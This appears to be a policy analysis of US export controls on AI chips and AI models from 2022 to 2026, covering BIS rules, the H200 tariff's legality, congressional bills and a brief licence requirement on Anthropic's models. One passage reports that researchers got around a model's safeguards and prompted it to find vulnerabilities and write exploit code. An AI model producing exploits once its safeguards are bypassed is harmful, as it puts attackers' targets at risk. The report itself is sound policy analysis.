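Congress would have trouble enacting the rule of 60. As long as the president keeps his rule at 45, the pivot will sustain a veto of anything stricter. Congress therefore needs a president who agrees to the change, a president whose rule is so low that the pivot would vote to override his veto, or a bill that also contains something the president wants. A broad waiver in the statute would give most of the power back, because the president could waive the rule down to 45 and again rely on the pivot to sustain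 his veto.

The model is a simplification in which strictness is the only issue, everyone knows everyone else's position, and nobody trades a vote on exports for something else. It also combines the two chambers into one, where any bill with enough support gets a vote.

Committee power shows how much the last assumption matters. Suppose a chairman prefers 40 and can keep any bill off the floor. A presidential rule of 25 leaves him 15 points from what he wants. If he lets a bill through, Congress will pass 60, which is 20 points away. He will therefore block the bill, and the president can keep the rule at 25 even though the pivot is still at 45.

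### Which cases does the model explain?

Reagan's 1986 missile sale to Saudi Arabia fits closely, because dropping the Stingers made the sale just acceptable to 34 senators. The 2019 sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates look more like the example with party loyalty, because enough Republicans supported Trump that he didn't need to offer a concession.

The model also explains why the 1998 satellite law lasted while the computer threshold kept rising. Presidents needed a majority in Congress to change the satellite law, but they could raise the threshold themselves, so it worked much like a restriction set by the executive.

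The model alone doesn't explain how the satellite law and the Toshiba sanctions passed. Both followed scandals and were part of larger bills that the president was willing to sign for other reasons. The oil and farm exemptions depended on side deals, which the model rules out by assuming that members care only about how strict the controls are.

On encryption the positions were reversed, and the president wanted stricter controls than Congress did. The 1999 House bill had too few sponsors to override a veto, so if sponsorship was a good guide to the final vote, Clinton could have kept the controls. He relaxed them anyway, probably because of pressures that the model leaves out, such as foreign competition.

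Reagan also backed down in 1982 without losing an override vote. He had extended his controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign companies, including European subsidiaries of American firms. Two bills to repeal the controls failed, although the House vote was close, at 206 to 203. Reagan lifted the controls after five months. Koh and Yoo give most of the credit to European governments, which had encouraged their companies to ignore the controls. The model does not account for this kind of resistance from allies.

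If presidents knew exactly where the pivotal legislator stood, they would not choose policies that Congress could overturn, and overrides like Carter's defeat over oil fees would never happen. When an override does happen, the president has either misjudged Congress or decided that the fight is worth losing.

The model explains the 2001 export bill least well. President Bush supported the Senate's version, so a veto was never the obstacle. The House dispute was largely about how much power the Defense Department should have, which a scale of strictness does not capture. ECRA's drafters later avoided that question.

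## How long have executive controls on AI exports lasted?

A president with enough votes to sustain a veto can tighten or loosen an export rule at any time, and presidents have done both with AI chips. The United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, under presidents of both parties, but the terms have changed much faster. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the executive announced at least four restrictions on AI chips, AI models or the companies that buy American technology, then dropped, reversed or suspended each within 120 days, all without a vote in Congress.

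### The chronology

BIS usually acts through interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has considered public comments. It can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company that a particular export needs a licence. The days in the table run from the date the government released or published a rule, or notified the company.

| Date | Measure | Legal instrument | Stated reason | What happened next |
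|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools going to China | Interim final rule | Chinese use of the chips in weapons, military planning and human rights abuses | BIS tightened it after 375 days |
| 17 October 2023 | Broader chip thresholds and more destinations | Interim final rules | Chips designed to avoid the 2022 limits, and diversion through other countries | BIS added memory chips after 412 days |
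| 13 January 2025 | Diffusion rule, with worldwide chip licensing and controls on model weights | Interim final rule | Keeping advanced AI with trusted partners | BIS said after 120 days that it would not enforce it |
| 9 April 2025 | Licence for Nvidia's H20 | Letter to Nvidia | Risk of use in Chinese supercomputers | The administration reversed course after 96 days |
| 30 September 2025 | Affiliates rule | Interim final rule | Listed companies buying through subsidiaries | BIS suspended it after 41 days |
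| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Final rule | Security benefits of American leadership in AI | Still in place when BIS tightened other chip rules 308 days later |
| 12 June 2026 | Licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models | Letter to Anthropic | Risk of military-intelligence use | Commerce eased it after 14 days and lifted it after 18 |
| 19 November 2026 | Controls on chips that Chinese companies use remotely | Interim final rule | Evasion through data centres in other countries | Comments open until 19 January 2027 |

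The Biden administration's 2022 and 2023 rules each lasted a little over a year before BIS tightened them. The government had to keep changing the technical limits even while its policy was steady. The 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its chips and kept selling them to China. In 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed as a test and added a limit on computing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new limits.

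The diffusion rule shows how much a control's measured duration depends on which event is treated as its end. Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and allied governments. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until 19 November 2026, 675 days after releasing it. For 555 of those days, companies had to plan around a rule that was still on the books but that BIS had said it would not enforce. The law firm says it was unclear in this period which parts remained valid.

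The H20 reversal did not even require a new rule. The government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the chip, and on 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had assured the company they would grant licences. The requirement stayed in place, but officials changed how they would answer applications. Khawam explains that David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. In December President Trump applied the same reasoning to the H200, a far more powerful chip.

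The affiliates rule covers more than AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps lists of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence, and the rule extended those restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. Without it, a listed company can keep buying through a subsidiary that is not on a list. BIS suspended the rule for a year after trade talks with China, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单* (2025). The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. By then the suspension will have lasted 426 days, about ten times as long as the rule was in force. BIS used ECRA's exemption from public comment to issue the extension, and it put off considering the comments it had already received on the rule.

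### What stayed in place

The licence requirement for advanced chips going to China has survived all of these changes, and so has the worldwide reach of the American rules, which apply to many chips made abroad with American technology. When BIS removed the diffusion rule in November 2026, it kept that reach and restored the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries. Morrison Foerster see a clear long-term trend of expanding controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

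Their description fits the number of products and destinations under control better than the treatment of the best chips that China can buy. Under the 2022 rule, applications to send such chips to Chinese companies generally faced a presumption of denial. That policy lasted 1,196 days before BIS made the exception for the H200, and it still applies to more powerful chips. It lasted longer than the other settings, but the president needed only a few weeks to go from announcing the change to publishing the rule.

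Whether the licence requirement survives is a poor guide to how restrictive policy will be. An administration that wants to allow chip sales has good reason to keep the requirement, because it can attach conditions only to sales that need its permission. Without the requirement, the Trump administration could not have made Nvidia test its chips in the United States, where the government could collect a tariff on them.

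### The terms for the H200

Khawam reports that the volume cap, set at half of American sales, would still allow China nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The cap also rises as American customers buy more, so it does little to stop China from building up a large stock.

Exporters must certify that they have checked their customers, mainly to keep the Chinese military from using the chips. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, doubt that anyone can verify these checks, because buyers can redirect chips once they are in China and the likeliest buyers have documented ties to the military. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that no permissive policy could be enforced and that the government should therefore ban all AI chip exports to China. The doubts about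 verification seem well founded, but whether they justify a complete ban depends on how much a given number of chips would help China's armed forces and how soon Chinese factories could replace the chips.

Few chips have reached China so far. The US government granted H200 licences in May 2026, but Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of its data centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Sales have been low partly because Chinese officials told large technology companies to pause their orders after the December announcement. The officials later gave conditional approvals, but reportedly required companies to buy Chinese chips as well. The volume cap has therefore not been tested, and the Chinese government has probably held back sales more than the American conditions have.

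The remaining condition is a 25 percent tariff. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan and would ordinarily go straight to the buyer. Because the required laboratory test takes place in the United States, Nvidia has to import them first, and the tariff applies when they arrive. For example, the tariff on a chip valued at $30,000 by customs would be $7,500. Nvidia can then export the chip to China if it has a licence.

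President Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026, the day before BIS published its rule. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and the commerce secretary can add more. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds it unclear whether any chip that stays in the country will incur the tariff.

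### Is the tariff lawful?

The president used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him "adjust the imports" of a product if the commerce secretary finds that those imports threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power includes charging import fees, and in *Learning Resources* it noted that section 232, unlike IEEPA, authorises duties. The general power to impose tariffs under section 232 is therefore fairly secure.

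This tariff is harder to defend because its purpose may be to charge for permission to export. The commerce secretary had found that the United States depended too heavily on foreign chips, but a tax on chips that enter the country only for testing does little to reduce that dependence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what section 232 allows. The government can reply that Nvidia could avoid the tariff by making the chips in the United States, which would reduce the dependence. It can also argue that courts have traditionally deferred to presidents under tariff laws, although the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* made deference to the executive's reading of statutes less certain.

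ECRA's ban on licence fees is a separate problem because it covers any fee charged "in connection with" an application. Opponents can argue that the ban covers any charge tied to an export licence, whatever statute imposes it, and that the government designed the tariff and the licensing rule as a pair. Supporters can answer that the tariff does not depend on the licence, because it would not apply to a chip made in the United States and sold to China. No court appears to have interpreted the fee ban.

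The Constitution also bans export taxes. The Supreme Court has read the ban broadly enough to strike down taxes on things closely tied to exporting, including bills of lading (a cargo's shipping documents) and marine insurance for exported goods. It has allowed general taxes that also fall on exporters, such as a tax on a company's whole net income. The government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match their use of it fairly closely. A tariff set as a percentage of a chip's value doesn't look like payment for a laboratory test, and the administration has not claimed that it is.

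The constitutional objection seems the strongest of the three. If the chips enter the United States only because of the testing rule, and then leave for China, the tariff falls on them because they are going to be exported. The government still has a real argument that the charge is not an export tax, since customs officers collect it on an import. If the government lost on either of the other two objections, Congress could amend section 232 or the fee ban to authorise the arrangement, but it could not authorise an export tax.

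A court may never decide these questions, because the companies with the clearest right to sue have little reason to. Nvidia pays the tariff, but if it sued and won, the government could refuse the licences. A member of the public who opposes the sales would struggle to show a personal injury, and ECRA limits court review of BIS's decisions. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that ECRA prohibits the payments, but they asked for access to the company's records rather than a ruling to stop the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service concludes that if nobody with a right to sue does so, Congress's response may in practice determine whether the executive has this power.

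### Eighteen days of controls on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyberdefence partners. Three days later Commerce ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately.

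The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, which made the decision hard for outsiders to assess.

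Commerce used an "is informed" letter and cited two legal grounds. One was a provision of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a BIS regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the law firm knew of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

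It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export at all. A customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside its rules if the customer received no underlying technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also stated in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it.

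The government could reply that access to a model gradually gives the technology away, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train another model to imitate its answers, a method known as distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet BIS does not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is a good one, but distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code, and the essay does not settle how much that should matter.

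Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled product. A company clearly does release a model's answers to users. The letter did not rely on this theory, and it named the two models without identifying any controlled product their answers would help make.

Mayer Brown also infers that BIS currently lacks power over remote access from a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would explicitly grant it. This is weaker evidence than the agency's own opinions, because legislators often propose bills merely to remove doubt about existing law.

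Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, and Anthropic continued to consult the government about adding more.

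Some of the restriction's effects outlasted it. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It also promised the government wider access to some future models before release, quicker warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for official testing. The company argued that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

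OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, without an export order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had asked the company to release it only to vetted partners. After the order to Anthropic, a developer had reason to take such a request seriously.

No court ruled on the legal theory. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, and a restriction that lasts a few weeks will often end before a judge can consider it.

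### After the Trump–Xi meeting

Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026. Senate Democrats used it to press for votes on chip legislation, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of negotiating away export controls. A White House spokesman replied that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Some evidence supported each side, since the administration had loosened its H200 policy but was also trying to stop smugglers from getting Nvidia's more advanced chips to China.

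American and Chinese officials held trade talks from 20 to 23 September, and the effect on export controls became visible in November, when BIS extended its suspension of the affiliates rule by two months. On the day BIS published the extension, China announced that it would keep suspending its export controls on 16 American organisations for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It did the same for separate measures against 11 organisations, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). The matching periods suggest that the affiliates rule now depends more on the trade truce than on any new assessment of how listed companies use their subsidiaries.

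Within a week, policy on chips moved the other way. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (AP, 2026) described the former executive as a suspected Chinese government agent. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Megaspeed was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The company said it took its obligations under American export law extremely seriously.

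Three days after the resignation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the content, because lawyers had expected some of the changes and a rule this detailed would be hard to write in three days. BIS disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. ECRA delegates power broadly enough that the president can have whichever officials he trusts draft a rule, which BIS then issues under its own name.

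The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

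$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}.$$

Operators cannot avoid the requirement by spreading the work over several sites, because linked data centres count as one. It also applies if an operator already has the chips and later starts serving such customers above the threshold.

This approach avoids much of the legal trouble with the Anthropic letter. BIS attached the licence requirement to the export or transfer of the chip and treated remote customers as part of the chip's end use, so it did not have to claim that renting computing power is itself an export. The approach is weaker for data centres that already served Chinese companies before the rule. They must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions", and Morrison Foerster consider some of BIS's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements contestable.

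BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it saw a risk of diversion, but it exempted qualifying American-owned buyers. It also deleted the control list's entry for AI model weights, which the diffusion rule had created. That entry would not have covered the Anthropic case, because customers never received the weights. But its deletion, five months after Commerce used a letter to shut down two AI models, leaves BIS with no standing rule written for such models.

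## Why did Congress drop AI chip limits in 2025 and take them up again in 2026?

While the executive was rewriting its chip rules, members of Congress tried twice to add their own limits to the annual defence bill. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but negotiators removed it after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. In December 2026 a stricter measure, the AI Overwatch Act, entered the final text of the defence bill for fiscal 2027, though neither chamber had voted on that text by 9 December. The best explanation for the stricter measure is President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China, and congressional leaders probably left it in the bill because of a scandal over chips allegedly diverted to China.

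### American buyers first

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, offered a version of GAIN in September 2025. The text would have barred chipmakers from putting countries of concern ahead of American buyers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Under its stated aims, the Commerce Department would deny licences for the most powerful chips, including any with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, and withhold weaker chips from countries of concern while American buyers were still waiting for them.

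If Nvidia could make 100,000 of one of these weaker chips in a year and American companies ordered 120,000, Chinese buyers would get none. If American orders fell to 80,000, the priority rule would not stop Nvidia from selling the other 20,000 to China. That part of the bill would therefore have weakened as factories caught up with demand.

The Senate passed GAIN as part of its own defence bill in October 2025. The bill passed by 77 votes to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). That is more than two-thirds, but senators were voting on the whole bill, so the margin is weak evidence of support for chip limits.

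The House and Senate then had to agree on a common text, and at that stage leaders can drop a provision without a recorded vote. Nvidia led the lobbying against GAIN and the White House backed the effort, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The provision had supporters in both parties, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) noted, but once it was dropped they could object only by voting against the whole defence bill. In 1998 the defence bill had protected the satellite transfer from a veto, but GAIN was dropped before it could benefit from the same protection.

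A month later BIS adopted a milder version of the same idea. Its H200 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, but BIS can drop this condition without asking Congress.

### From a review to a ban

Trump announced the H200 decision the same month Congress dropped GAIN. On 19 December 2025, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) described the first draft as setting up oversight similar to that for arms sales. Commerce would have to notify Congress before allowing any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's H20 to be sold to adversaries, and members would have 30 days to respond.

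Democrats wanted stricter limits. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced his own bill to ban sales of the most advanced chips, including the H200. Mast added a narrower ban to his bill, covering only chips more powerful than the H200. Democrats then supported the bill, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026), though Meeks said he still wished it prohibited H200 sales directly. The committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present.

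In June Mast offered the January design again, as an amendment to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would create two classes of data centre chip. Commerce could license "covered" chips for China after a review by Congress. For "restricted" chips, Commerce "shall deny all licenses for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer". The text contains no waiver.

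A chip is covered if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, if it scores lower but has a high enough performance density, or if its memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. A chip becomes restricted at a total processing performance of 21,000. For any chip "first marketed for sale after January 1, 2026", the restricted level falls to 4,800, again with lower limits for chips with high performance density.

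| Chip | Processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result for a sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | About 2,370 | About 4,000 | Review |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | About 4,800 | Review |
| Nvidia's top Blackwell chips | Above 21,000 | About 8,000 | Denial |
| Hypothetical chip launched in 2027 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Denial |
| Hypothetical copy of the H20 launched in 2027 | About 2,370 | About 4,000 | Review |

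Khawam concludes that the lower level for new chips would stop companies from designing around the rules, but this is too strong. The test for new chips omits memory bandwidth, so a copy of the H20 would face a review rather than a ban. That matters because high memory bandwidth is particularly useful for running trained AI models.

### What the review would require

Before approving a covered chip for China, Commerce would have to send two committees the application and the proposed licence, then wait 30 days. The wait would be 60 days for submissions between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress usually takes its summer recess. Officials would also have to certify, among other things, that the sale will not harm the American lead over China in total computing power, and that they have enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not support or enable" China's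 military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities.

These certifications would be hard to give if read literally. Every H200 that reaches China adds to China's computing power, and Chinese law can require companies to help the security services. An administration determined to allow sales could still sign them. The amendment would become part of ECRA, which exempts BIS from most judicial review, so a competitor or a security group could not easily challenge a doubtful certification in court.

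Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If he took all ten, Congress would have less than three weeks to pass the resolution, and would then have to override his veto before the 30 days ran out. The text also lacks the arms export law's shortcuts for getting a resolution to the Senate floor, so opponents could filibuster. As with arms sales, the notice is probably more useful to Congress than the power to block. Khawam expects the notice to bring sales into public view and make the administration use political capital on them.

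The House text would also terminate any licence already granted for sending covered chips to a country of concern. Commerce would have to refuse new applications "within one business day" until 14 days after it sends Congress an American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy, a government-wide plan for staying ahead of China. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could shorten the freeze by submitting it early.

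For 24 months after submitting the strategy, Commerce could not change the technical limits for either class of chip. After that, it could change them if a majority of the interagency Operating Committee agreed, Commerce consulted Congress 30 days ahead, and the change had "no adverse impact on the national security of the United States".

One part of the bill would loosen controls by letting American cloud companies that qualify as "trusted" send chips to their own data centres in most countries without the usual licences. These companies would have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, and owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company. The Commerce Department would write the remaining standards and decide which companies meet them.

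### Into the defence bill

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two other senators from each party. It covers the same classes of chip and has the same 30-day wait, but has no clause on a joint resolution. The omission changes little, because Congress can pass a law against a sale whether or not an earlier law provides for this.

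By mid-July Banks had added the measure to the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The House passed its defence bill that month by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines, Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The full Senate took longer, so when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two bills in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, they used the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

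The common text that negotiators released on 8 December contains Overwatch and two related measures, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. According to The Business Times, Overwatch is now meant to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Meeks had said in January that the committee's version would block them for at least two years. If the 18 months began when the bill became law at the end of December, they would end in mid-2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. The 24-month block in Mast's text would probably have lasted until Trump's final weeks in office or beyond.

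Banks has also started calling the measure "SI Overwatch", after "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI.

### Which bills limit the executive?

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smuggling. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a version in August 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It would have given the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips, which might, for example, let a chip confirm which country it is in. The drafters argued that better detection could allow larger and faster shipments to friendly countries. Huizenga's 2026 text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, begins more cautiously, with an assessment of which mechanisms would work reliably.

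The MATCH (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) Act covers the machines that make chips. The text introduced in the US Congress listed Chinese companies, such as Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, that "warrant comprehensive export controls". In April 2026 Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). He based the case on the advantage that America and its allies have in chipmaking equipment and software. The version in the defence bill presses allies to stop maintaining machines in Chinese chip factories, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The obvious target is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced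 machines.

MATCH also helps answer the main argument against a chip ban, which is that Chinese companies will buy more from Chinese factories if the United States refuses to sell them chips. Its limits on equipment make it harder for those factories to expand.

Other proposals would mainly give Commerce more power or information. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce control the rental of computing power over the internet. The ENFORCE Act, which Michael McCaul of Texas introduced in 2024, would have let it control exports of AI systems themselves. Congress did not pass that bill, and Commerce relied on older provisions when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. That same month, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Gottheimer complained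 that China could avoid the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy" (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*).

| Measure | What it would control | Effect on the executive |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chip sales to China while Americans wait | Limits its discretion |
| Overwatch, restricted chips | The most powerful chips and most new ones | Removes its discretion for a time |
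| Overwatch, covered chips | Chips such as the H200 | Delays its decisions |
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking equipment | Requires tighter controls and extends their reach abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Security features of chips | Gives it more to regulate |
| Remote Access Security Act | Rented computing power | Widens its power |
| Cloud Security Act | Reports from cloud companies | Gives it more information |
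| ENFORCE Act | AI systems | Widens its power |

A bill that widens Commerce's power is easier for a member of the president's party to support, because the president can choose not to use the power. Such a bill also would not prevent the kind of decision that led to Overwatch, since the H200 rule allowed sales that Commerce already had the authority to refuse.

The three acts in the defence bill cover chips and chipmaking equipment. None settles whether Commerce can restrict foreign access to an AI model.

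### The case against the bills

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, made the administration's case before the January vote by sharing a post claiming that Overwatch "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China" and adding, "Correct." He was right that it would limit Trump's options, because a president who must refuse to sell Blackwell chips cannot offer them to Xi Jinping in return for something else. Mast's supporters think that is a benefit, because they do not want the chips to be part of any trade deal.

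Darrell Issa, a California Republican who voted present, objected that the bill "begins to put us into the position of being a regulator" and said that "Congress is not a good regulator." He worried that a review at the end of the process would delay production, and suggested moving it to the beginning. Adding a 30-day wait to the 90 days that departments already have could extend a decision to 120 days, or 150 in summer. An earlier review would save time, but members would have to judge an application before officials had decided what conditions to attach.

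Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should leave the chip provisions out. He wrote that a bill without them could protect American technology "without harming the AI chip industry". Beijing also objected to the measures, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

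According to Techkoll, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that China should be able to buy earlier generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure. Sacks made much the same argument for selling the H200. It weighs against cancelling H200 licences but does little to support sales of Blackwell chips, which are a newer generation.

Khawam supports congressional oversight but sees a case for applying the review to the most powerful chips too, instead of banning them. Officials could then quietly withdraw a sale after learning that Congress would object. This would work only if the administration took objections seriously, and its treatment of arms sales since 2025 gives members little reason to expect that it would.

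In the days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the bill, two of which contained the same typo. Several claimed that the bill would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China. This was false, because the bill gives Congress a chance to block sales but no power to approve them. The publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns, but did not identify who had paid for this one. Mast blamed Nvidia, which has not confirmed any connection.

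### Why the result differed

The H200 decision explains why the second bill was stricter. In 2025 the presumption of denial still covered chips of that class, so members who wanted to keep them from China could mostly rely on the executive until December. The committee voted six days after BIS published the H200 rule, and Mast, its Republican chairman, openly told Sacks that he would advise the president against the sales.

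Mast also wrote the bill so that other Republicans could support it without rejecting Trump's decision outright. The ban covers chips that Trump had not agreed to sell, and Mast presented it as continuing the president's own limits. He said the administration had given him technical assistance with the text. When Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a statement that H200 sales endanger national security, the committee rejected it along party lines, but Democrats still got a ban on chips better than the H200.

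But the H200 decision alone cannot explain the outcome. GAIN also had bipartisan support but failed in the last round of negotiations. Overwatch reached the same stage with a White House adviser and Nvidia publicly opposed to it.

By the final negotiations in 2026, Nvidia was a much weaker lobbyist. Huang had resigned in November over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia had since rehired him. Prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, helped smuggle Nvidia products to China. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee asked Huang whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. According to Techkoll, he acknowledged that some had got there despite the restrictions.

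The Business Times reported that criticism of Huang had "propelled lawmakers to back the package". Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks told a defence forum the hearing had "made the case" for passing the bill now. The hearing itself was less important than these accounts suggest, because Overwatch had been in the Senate's bill since July, four months before Huang resigned. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, had also agreed to include the three acts before the hearing began.

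Scott's agreement mattered because his committee is responsible for dual-use export law, and leaders normally ask the responsible committee before adding measures in its area to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the acts and needed only Scott's approval. Huang's testimony cannot have persuaded him, but the scandal may have. Scott was about to question Nvidia in public about chips reaching China, so it would have been awkward for him to hold up a bill on the same subject.

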